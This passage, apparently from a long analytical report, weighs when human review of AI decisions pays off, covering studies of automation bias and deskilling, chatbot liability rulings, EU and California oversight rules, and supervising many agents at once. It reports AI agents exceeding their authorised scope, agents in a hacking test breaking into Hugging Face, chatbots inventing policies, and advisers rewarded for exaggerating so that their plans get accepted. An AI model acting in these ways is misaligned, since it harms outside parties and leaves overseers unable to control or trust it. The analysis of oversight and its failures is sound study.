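A business strategy is harder still to check. Suppose an AI recommends that the insurer start selling flood cover. A sound plan may lose money for years because of bad weather, and the directors will never see what would have happened without it. It is therefore hard to measure how many bad strategies they catch. To judge this one, they also need almost as much knowledge of floods as it took to write it. The check may still be worth paying for because the stakes are high. If one such plan in ten would lose $10 million and the directors catch only a fifth of the bad ones, their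 review is worth about $200,000 per plan.

### How a reviewer can make things worse

Reviewers who catch errors may also overrule correct results. As before, let *p* be the AI's success rate and *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects. Let *f* be the share of correct results that the reviewer spoils. The success rate after review is

*p*·(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)·*d*,

which is higher than *p* only if

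*d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

The right side grows quickly as AI improves. For a reviewer who corrects 80% of errors, the most she can spoil without doing net harm is:

| AI's success rate | Share of correct results she can spoil |
|---|---|
| 73% | 30% |
| 95% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% |

This assumes that all mistakes cost the same. If a wrongful payment costs the insurer ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, a reviewer who looks only for wrongful payments can wrongly refuse up to ten valid claims for each wrongful payment she stops before her mistakes cost more than she saves.

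*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on this, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. For the tasks in those experiments, a company would on average have done better by using only the stronger of the two.

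The average combines gains and losses, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Pairs outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but underperformed the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

An experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks illustrates this. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time and the two together 69%, so people must have changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones.

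These results count heavily against the third premise, but they don't show that all supervision is useless. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Human-AI pairs did better at creating content than at choosing between fixed options, although their gain in creating content over whichever of the two did better alone was not statistically significant. Most of the experiments measured average performance, whereas an insurer may keep a reviewer mainly to prevent a few very expensive mistakes.

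The same arithmetic helps explain why human partners in advanced chess went from helping the programs to hurting them. As the programs improved, they made fewer errors for people to correct, but people kept making their own. If a program plays 99.9% of moves correctly and a partner corrects 80% of its errors, the partner does net harm by spoiling more than about one move in 1,250. In games of 40 moves, that is one mistake, such as a mouse slip, about every 31 games. Human preparation of openings stayed useful because it happens before the game, when people have time to work out ideas that can still help a faster program.

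Branwen suspects that airline pilots have reached a similar point. Human error now causes most accidents, and he is unsure whether a pilot watching an autopilot makes a flight safer. Accident records can't settle the question because they leave out the crashes that pilots prevented. Chess is easier to judge because a program can play the same position with and without a human partner.

### Medical diagnosis

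Doctors may not benefit from an AI's help even when it diagnoses better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance in a later trial, and other work suggests that training doctors to use AI may help.

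These physicians probably trusted the AI too little. *Automation bias* is the opposite error, in which people accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

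If the insurer's reviewers did no better than this, their checks would be worth much less. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth $38 per claim. A check that catches 45.5% is worth about $22, and one that catches 19.8% is worth about $9. The experiment used invented suggestions and put no patients at risk, so its figures may not carry over to real clinics. But it does show that requiring an expert's approval doesn't guarantee an independent judgement.

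*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It also reports that people defer more to AI as its answers become harder to check, so the most expensive checks may also catch the smallest share of errors. Showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help. Explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that they made no significant difference on average.

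The people AI helps most may also be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The gains shrank sharply when the suggestions were biased. A hospital that uses AI to replace scarce specialists would therefore lose some of the people best able to notice the AI's mistakes.

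The evidence from real clinics is less worrying so far. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. The researchers found no systematic difference between these doctors' notes and those of doctors who worked without the chatbot, so the doctors do not seem to have copied its conclusions. They may have thought for themselves, or they may have largely ignored the chatbot. The trial doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

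### Loss of skill

A reviewer who rarely does the work may forget how to do it. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen as doctors examine the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after Polish hospitals introduced AI, doctors' detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, so the AI had no measurable effect on them. Among the inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after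 its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases.

The Norwegian results suggest that a rapid loss of skill is far from inevitable, but they cover only 13 doctors, and two of the inexperienced ones performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. It is also unclear which doctors gain from the AI. A Danish trial of the same product, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a significant benefit for experts but not for others. The overall detection rate rose from 46.6% to 59.1%, almost the same gain as among experts, so the less experienced doctors may have improved about as much but been too few for a clear result.

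All these doctors still performed the whole examination themselves. A claims handler who spends years approving an AI's payments gets much less practice, so he may lose more skill than they did. The insurer could guard against this by having him settle some claims without AI. That would add to the cost of supervision, but it would also show whether he can still do the job.

### AI that checks AI

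AI can make human review cheaper by selecting what people check. Suppose a checking program flags 10% of the insurer's claims, and these contain 80% of the errors. A flagged claim is then eight times as likely to be wrong as the average claim. The $6 reviewer pays for himself until the AI is right about 99.2% of the time if he reads every claim, and until it is right about 99.9% of the time if he reads only the flagged ones. Reading only flagged claims also cuts the number to review by 90%, so the insurer needs far fewer reviewers.

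The same program can also replace the reviewer. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the program corrects 90% of its errors before anyone sees them. If the reviewer would catch 80% of the remaining errors, his check is now worth only $3.80 per claim, and the insurer saves money by dropping it. The software company that He and colleagues studied made a similar change late in the study, when it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, with no person involved.

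This saving depends on how independent the checker is. A program that catches 90% of errors in general may catch only half of those made by a system built on the same model, because both misread the same invoices in the same way. A human check would then be worth $19 per claim, and an insurer that had dropped it would lose $13 per claim without knowing.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues offers some evidence on how well AI checks work. In five cases, an agent's helpers invented or misreported results. The agent in charge was told to double-check their work, and it caught all five. The AI reviewers also found many of the faults that the human experts later found in the finished papers. But they listed the most serious faults alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated both as similarly important.

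The AI reviewers were more lenient than the experts too. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on that verdict. Since both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good one.

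An insurer can test its checker by having people review a random sample of the claims the checker has passed. Reviewing one claim in 20 at $6 each costs an average of 30 cents per passed claim. The sample will show roughly how many errors get through, if the reviewers can recognise them, but most of those errors will remain uncorrected.

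## Who answers for mistakes: law, liability and insurance

However an insurer arranges its checks, some wrong decisions will reach customers. A customer whose claim the software wrongly refused can't sue the software, and no regulator can fine it or take away its licence. Supporters of supervised AI therefore argue that a company needs a person who answers for the result, and that it will still need one when the technology is much better. The argument combines three separate claims:

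- *The law requires a person.* A company that leaves out a required check risks a penalty.
- *Liability makes errors expensive.* Courts order the company to pay for the harm its AI does to others.
- *Customers pay for someone to blame.* They prefer a reviewed service to a cheaper one that nobody reviews.

These claims affect the checking condition differently. Let *F* be the expected penalty for leaving out a required check, and *b* the extra price that customers will pay for a reviewed decision. A check then pays when

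(1 − *p*)·*d*·(*L* − *r*) + *F* + *b* > *v* + *w*.

Liability raises *L*, which the formula multiplies by the error rate, so its effect shrinks as the AI improves. The penalty and price premium terms, *F* and *b*, don't depend on the error rate. At 99.9% accuracy, with errors costing $1,000 each, human review was worth $0.76 per claim and cost $6. A penalty or price premium worth $5.24 per claim would cover the difference, and one worth $6 would cover the full cost of review even if the AI never made a mistake.

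### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
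- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each decision. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a supervisor on the loop who has a working stop button and enough training to know when to use it could satisfy the article in many cases. So for most high-risk systems, the Act gives a company a reason to employ people who can intervene, without necessarily giving it a reason to make the system wait for their approval.

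The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96% if they err independently. With the earlier figures for insurance claims, the first reviewer is worth $38 per claim and the second adds $7.60, slightly more than the $6 that each review costs. If the AI were right more than about 96% of the time, the second review would cost more than it saved. A company that followed the checking condition would then use one reviewer, but a rule like this would still require two.

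These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and credit scoring. According to the law firm Freshfields, that date was impractical, partly because the technical standards developers need to show compliance would not be ready. The EU therefore passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for those areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, machinery and toys, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Ordinary motor claims are in neither group, so this article would not require the insurer to have a human oversee claims for dented doors.

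### Dismissals, medicine and court filings

California has a narrower rule that sets out the reviewer's duties in much more detail. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which from 1 July 2027 bars employers from dismissing or disciplining an employee solely on the output of an automated system. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, using the information behind the output or other evidence such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

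The law requires more than a signature, but it seems to let the reviewer choose which evidence to check. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* suggests that complaints by Meta employees may have helped prompt the new laws. They alleged that a biased AI tool used to select people for redundancy had disproportionately chosen those who took medical leave. A reviewer who checked only the data behind such a choice might find accurate records of low output and approve it, while one who also interviewed the employee's manager would learn about the leave.

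The financial penalty is small, at $500 per violation according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, it costs $120, so the fine alone justifies the review only if an employer who skips it has more than a 24% chance of being fined. The state's labour commissioner can also order remedies such as reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), and those could cost far more. Employees can't sue under the law themselves. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says enforcement belongs to the commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors. But the employer must tell a dismissed employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result,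 and must say whom to contact about it. This makes a missing review easier to discover. Many employers will also obey the law without calculating their chance of being fined.

Some professions already reserve decisions for people with a licence. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Another new law stops lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs entirely to AI. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every document filed for a client, to certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Despite this rule, a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and no one had looked up. The judge held two lawyers and their firm responsible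 under the rule and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

Most AI decisions don't require anyone's signature, so the accountability argument for those decisions depends on liability. The case lawyers cite most often is a small one about an airline fare. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the same answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought his flights. When he applied for the reduction, the airline refused.

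In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading statement as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

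The decision applies to automation in general, not only to AI. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may have been an older kind that gives scripted replies to keywords.

Two German courts reached similar results in 2026. In one case, a chatbot run by Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, wrongly described the company's two managing directors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm attributed the chatbot's answers to the company as its own conduct. The judgment, available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, records that the company's website had never called the two men specialists, though it had used the term for other doctors who worked there, so the company was responsible for a claim that no employee had written. The court ordered it to stop, and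 CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the case can still go to the Federal Court of Justice.

The other ruling came from the Regional Court of Munich in June. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Google's AI summaries had linked two local publishers to scams, a connection that none of the cited sources made. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and are able to check the sources themselves. The court rejected this and held Google directly liable. Air Canada had similarly argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its site. In both cases, the company wanted users to do the human checking at no cost to itself.

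A Chinese court was more sympathetic to the company. A general-purpose AI app gave a wrong campus address to a user who had asked about university admissions. The app then promised him ¥100,000 if its answer was wrong, and invited him to sue. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026. The court reasoned that an AI is not a legal person and can't act as anyone's representative, so its promise did not bind the developer. The developer had a duty to warn users clearly and take reasonable steps towards accuracy, but not to guarantee correct answers.

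Air Canada lost because its chatbot was not a separate legal person, and the Chinese developer won partly for the same reason. But Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, while the Chinese user asked a general model about somebody else's campus. An insurer whose AI misstates the insurer's own policy is much closer to Air Canada's position.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds no similar case decided in the United States by June 2026. But California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else shares the fault. DLA Piper also warns that companies may not be able to shift all the blame to their chatbot's developer or vendor. A company that uses AI may therefore have to pay for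 faults it cannot fix.

### How much liability adds

Small awards like Moffatt's do little to justify human checks. Suppose an airline employee could check each chatbot answer in one minute, at a cost of C$1, and would catch 80% of the errors. If each prevented award saved C$812, the checks would pay for themselves only if more than about one answer in 650 would otherwise lead to an award. Most misled customers never go to a tribunal. If one wrong answer in a hundred led to an award, the chatbot would have to be wrong about 15% of the time for the checks to break even.

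This leaves out the airline's legal costs and the customers it loses, but correcting the chatbot is still much cheaper than reviewing everything it writes. Air Canada's representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Liability gives a company a reason to make fewer errors, and for frequent, low-stakes decisions the obvious way to do that is often better software.

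Liability is more useful to supporters of supervision where a single error can do great harm. With a $6 check that catches 80% of errors, and a $50 cost for repairing each one, a check pays when the loss from a missed error exceeds:

| AI's success rate | Loss above which the check pays |
|---|---|
| 99% | $800 |
| 99.9% | $7,550 |
| 99.99% | $75,050 |

Each additional "nine" of accuracy, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means courts would have to award roughly ten times as much in damages to justify keeping the same reviewer. But damages normally depend on the harm done, which doesn't grow as errors become rarer. At 99.9% accuracy, a hospital whose AI could cause a $1 million injury would still gain about $800 from each check. For a $1,000 insurance claim, liability only delays the point at which the reviewer is no longer worth paying.

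### Insurance without a reviewer

A company can also buy insurance against its AI's mistakes, which lets it compensate customers even if nobody checked the AI's decision. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the insurance market Lloyd's of London began offering such cover in May 2025 through the start-up Armilla. The policies cover court claims by customers or others harmed by an AI product that performs badly.

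Whether this cover replaces human review depends on how it is priced. Here, "underwriter" means the company that sells the cover, and "insurer" means the motor insurer. If an AI is right 95% of the time and each error costs $1,000, errors cost an average of $50 per claim without review, so the underwriter has to charge at least $50. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors cuts the underwriter's expected cost to $10, and the insurer spends another $2 on repairs. The reviewer therefore still saves $38 per claim, the same as without the insurance.

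But the insurer gets that saving only if the underwriter knows about the reviewer and lowers the price. If every customer pays the same premium whether it checks or not, the insurer can dismiss the reviewer and leave the underwriter with the extra losses. Underwriters can guard against this by inspecting the AI's record, requiring checks, or making the customer pay part of each loss. They don't need to insist on human checks, because an automatic test that reduces losses as much as a person does should lead to the same premium.

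Insurance also removes a reason for supervision that isn't counted in the expected loss. A small company might pay for a reviewer because one mistake could bankrupt it, even if that mistake is very unlikely. Once the company can insure against the mistake at a reasonable price, it no longer needs the reviewer to protect it from bankruptcy.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were among the insurers asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from their policies. Where such exclusions apply, the company that uses the AI bears the losses and so has a reason to prevent them. Specialist cover like Armilla's can fill part of the gap, but the exclusions may make unsupervised AI expensive to insure until underwriters have enough records of past losses to price it.

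Like insurance, a developer's warranty against its AI system's errors can reduce what the company using the system loses when something goes wrong, which gives the company less reason to check. This seriously weakens the liability argument for human review, because anyone with enough money can accept liability. Legal requirements for review still apply. If the law requires an employer to corroborate a dismissal, an underwriter can't meet that requirement by paying damages to a wrongly dismissed employee.

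### What customers want from an accountable person

The third claim is that customers will pay more for a service with a person behind it. This may well be true for surgeons and lawyers, whose clients want someone to explain the decision and take responsibility for it. With the usual claims figures and an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, the insurer's customers would have to pay at least $5.24 more per claim for a reviewed decision. Few people claiming for a dented door are likely to pay that if an insurer that doesn't review its AI's decisions pays promptly and corrects its mistakes.

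Customers may also be satisfied if a person gets involved only after something goes wrong. In April 2025, an AI support bot at the coding company Cursor told a developer that each subscription now worked on only one device. According to PYMNTS, the bot had invented this policy, and news of it spread on Reddit and Hacker News. Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, then said publicly that no such policy existed. He hadn't approved the bot's message, and the company didn't need a reviewer in the loop for him to answer for it.

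Errors can be commercially expensive even when nobody sues. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded the authority the laboratories had given them. OpenAI paused some of its training. Reuters reported in September that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several laboratories, but Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the first of these incidents, so they may not have prompted it.

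A postponed product can cost a laboratory far more than an award like Moffatt's, so these events support the claim that companies have strong commercial reasons to control their agents. They are weaker evidence for requiring human approval of every action, since a laboratory can also respond with tighter permissions, better monitoring or outside inspection. California encouraged outside inspection with SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the senator supported the bill by pointing to the dangers of powerful systems combined with AI agents.

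### A person who only takes the blame

Even when a company keeps a person for accountability, that person may have little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the automation researcher Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

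Whether a company gains from such an arrangement depends on the liability rule. Suppose a missed error costs the insurer $400 of its own money and $600 in damages. Under one rule, it pays the damages however careful it was. Under another, it pays only if it was careless, and the courts accept any human review as proof of care. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer is worth this much per claim, before his wages:

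| | Company always pays damages | Company pays only if nobody reviewed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who catches 80% of errors | $38 | $44 |
| Reviewer who catches nothing | $0 | $30 |

Under the second rule, a reviewer who catches nothing saves the insurer $30 per claim, because his signature protects it from damages. As the AI improves, he can become a better choice than a careful reviewer. At 99% accuracy, all four figures fall to a fifth of their size. A careful review then saves $8.80 and costs $6, for a net gain of $2.80, while a click of approval saves $6 and costs 50 cents, for a net gain of $5.50. Under the first rule, the careful review still saves more than it costs, while the click saves nothing.

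Elish's objection is therefore strongest where a reviewer's signature can excuse the company. The German rulings attribute the AI's statements to the company itself, so blaming an employee would not have helped much. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and a company in that position might benefit from a review that only looked careful. It would benefit less if courts asked how long the reviewer spent on each decision and how often they rejected one.

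In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies make matters worse by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence that the kind of oversight required by Article 14 works.

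That goes too far as a general claim, since people did catch many of the AI's errors in tasks such as classifying birds. But Green makes a good point about the burden of proof. Article 14 requires companies to enable people to understand and override a system, which is different from showing that they do so when it is wrong. An insurer could test this by adding known errors to a reviewer's queue and counting how many he catches. Without some such test, a legal requirement for human supervision makes companies pay for it without ensuring that it works.

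### How long the rules will last

Legal requirements are the only part of the accountability argument that can keep a reviewer in place regardless of how accurate the AI is or what customers will pay, but legislators can change them. The EU postponed its human oversight duties for systems in areas such as employment and credit scoring by 16 months, a few days before they were due to apply. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Governor Newsom rejected an earlier version of California's rule on dismissals as "overly broad". That bill also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, all of which the 2026 law leaves out. A union and an employer can also waive the 2026 law through a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

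The EU delayed its oversight requirement without abandoning it, and California adopted a narrower law a year after its governor vetoed a broad one, so neither example shows a steady move towards fewer rules. But the pressure to relax such rules is likely to grow as AI improves. Suppose a law required the motor insurer to review a million claims a year at $6 each. If the AI were 95% accurate, the reviews would save the insurer $32 million a year after wages, and it would have no reason to object. If the AI were 99.9% accurate, they would cost the insurer $5.24 million a year more than they saved, and its rivals under the same law would also have reason to object.

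Rules that exist only to catch errors are the most exposed to this pressure, because better AI removes their purpose. Some rules also serve another purpose. For example, a dismissed employee in California will be able to contact a person about the decision, which she may want even if the software was right.

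## Human on the loop: supervising many agents without approving each step

An insurer that can't afford to have someone approve every claim could pay one supervisor to watch many agents and step in when something looks wrong. Putting a human on the loop in this way addresses Branwen's complaint that human overseers are slow, because the agents don't wait for approval. It also addresses much of the complaint that they are expensive, because one salary covers many agents. It is less clear how much control the supervisor still has.

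### The parts of the design

Human Rights Watch applied the phrase "human on the loop" to weapons. Armed forces might want a human on the loop for missile defence, where there may be no time to ask for approval, but an operator may still be able to switch the system off if it starts firing at the wrong targets.

A supervisor needs more than a screen to watch. A working design has roughly five parts, and companies that run driverless vehicles provide examples:

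- *Limits on permissions* set what agents and supervisors may do. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that remote staff at the trucking company Aurora can advise a truck but can't drive it.
- *Alerts* tell the supervisor where to look. An Aurora truck sends a request when it meets something like an unusual road closure.
- *A stop control* halts the work in a safe state. If nobody answers its request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.
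- *Escalation* passes a problem to someone with more authority. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a special US team at the robotaxi company Waymo can move a stopped vehicle.
- *Review afterwards* finds faults that nobody noticed at the time. Aurora records every remote session under the employee's own user identification, and its safety staff analyse any crash that happens during one.

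The insurer could build the same parts around its claims agents. It might cap payments at $500, alert the supervisor when one garage sends ten bills in a day, give her a button that freezes all payments, refer suspected fraud to a specialist, and check a sample of closed files each week.

### Supervision outside the research cycle

Drexler argues that people can supervise very fast AI research without slowing it down. *Participation* means working inside the research cycle, for example by choosing each experiment, and it can cause delays. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means watching things like information flows and resource use, so that people can intervene if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the cycle, so the research doesn't have to wait for them. In terms of Amdahl's law, a laboratory could cut the human share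 of each cycle to zero while people continue to guide and monitor the research.

He limits this argument to basic AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods, because research on these need not affect the outside world directly. He expects many applications to need extensive human involvement.

OpenAI's account of its own research partly fits this picture. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but OpenAI reports that people still set priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This may change, because OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes this system as working under human supervision, but Fortune (2026) expects it to set its own research questions with less human input.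 People would then give up some of their guidance of the work as well as their participation in it.

In July 2026, monitoring failed in a way that matters for Drexler's argument. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so activity inside the laboratory had direct effects outside it. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then shut down the service that ran its training environments, and restored it with much tighter restrictions. The shutdown worked, but it came a week too late to protect Hugging Face. Monitoring that doesn't delay research can still fall too far behind it to prevent harm.

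### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler also argues that when strategic decisions affect the world, people can benefit from an AI's ability and still choose for themselves, because an AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and less obvious standards of success than "tactical" ones, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. He concedes that competition will favour direct AI control of tactical decisions, where a short delay can mean losing.

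Drexler adds that people can take their time choosing a strategy that allows quick action. The United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows for an immediate counterstrike. If time is short, a leader can scan a list of good options and make a "quick, gut choice". Drexler therefore sees little benefit and increasing risk in giving up strategic control, and he expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

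Automated trading can lose money faster than a human supervisor can diagnose a fault. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes 97 automatic emails about the error that reached staff before the market opened. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and the staff did not act on them. When staff tried to fix the fault, they made it worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working. At that rate, the firm would have lost about $50 million even if a supervisor had diagnosed the fault in five minutes. People can set a limit months ahead that stops trading automatically, without waiting for a diagnosis.

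Cyber defence combines both kinds of decision. If someone breaks into the insurer's network, software may have to disconnect an infected laptop within seconds. If it disconnects the wrong one, an employee loses an hour's work, so the insurer can leave that decision to the software. Shutting down the whole claims system is far more expensive, but waiting for the directors to meet could be worse. The directors can decide beforehand what the software may shut down and for how long, as nuclear planners do. This works only for attacks that somebody has foreseen. Drexler thinks surprises that call for a new strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, but that is harder to assume when the attacker also has advanced AI.

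His argument works best for corporate strategy. The directors' review of the plan to sell flood cover was worth about $200,000. If the plan would earn $10 million a year, each week of delay costs about $190,000. The review is therefore worthwhile if it takes a few days, but it loses money if it takes a month.

### Who writes the options

Choosing from a list gives people less control if the AI that writes it can steer them towards its own choice. Drexler considers an adviser trained to bring about good results. Suppose the flood plan would earn $10 million, and the directors would accept an honest description half the time but an exaggerated one 90% of the time. The average profit would be $5 million with the honest description and $9 million with the exaggerated one, so this training rewards exaggeration.

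He proposes training the adviser on the results that would follow *if* the client accepted its advice. If accepted, the plan earns $10 million however the adviser describes it, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. But he admits that competition may undo this, because an AI that tells customers what they like to hear may sell better than an honest one.

The proposal also does little about options missing from the list. If every option involves flood cover, the directors may never consider spending the money on cheaper motor policies. If they choose by instinct from a single list, they leave most of the decision to the person or AI that wrote it. They could instead ask a second AI, from a different developer, for its own list, or reject all the options and explain why.

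### How many agents one person can supervise

Suppose each agent needs *λ* interventions per hour, and each intervention takes *h* hours of the supervisor's time. (Here *h* is a length of time, not the human share in Amdahl's law.) With *N* agents, the interventions take *Nλh* hours of work every hour. If the supervisor can spend a share *u* of her time on them, she can keep up as long as *Nλh* is no more than *u*, so the largest number of agents she can supervise is

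*N* = *u*/(*λh*).

With *u* at 0.7 and interventions of six minutes, a supervisor on $60 an hour could manage:

| | One intervention per agent every 2 hours | One every 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per supervisor | 14 | 140 |
| Supervisor's wage per agent-hour | $4.29 | $0.43 |
| Remaining attention per agent each hour | 77 seconds | 8 seconds |

As agents become more reliable, supervision gets cheaper, but each agent gets less attention. The last row divides the 30% of her time that interventions don't take up among all the agents. With 140 agents, she has about eight seconds an hour per agent to notice problems it hasn't reported.

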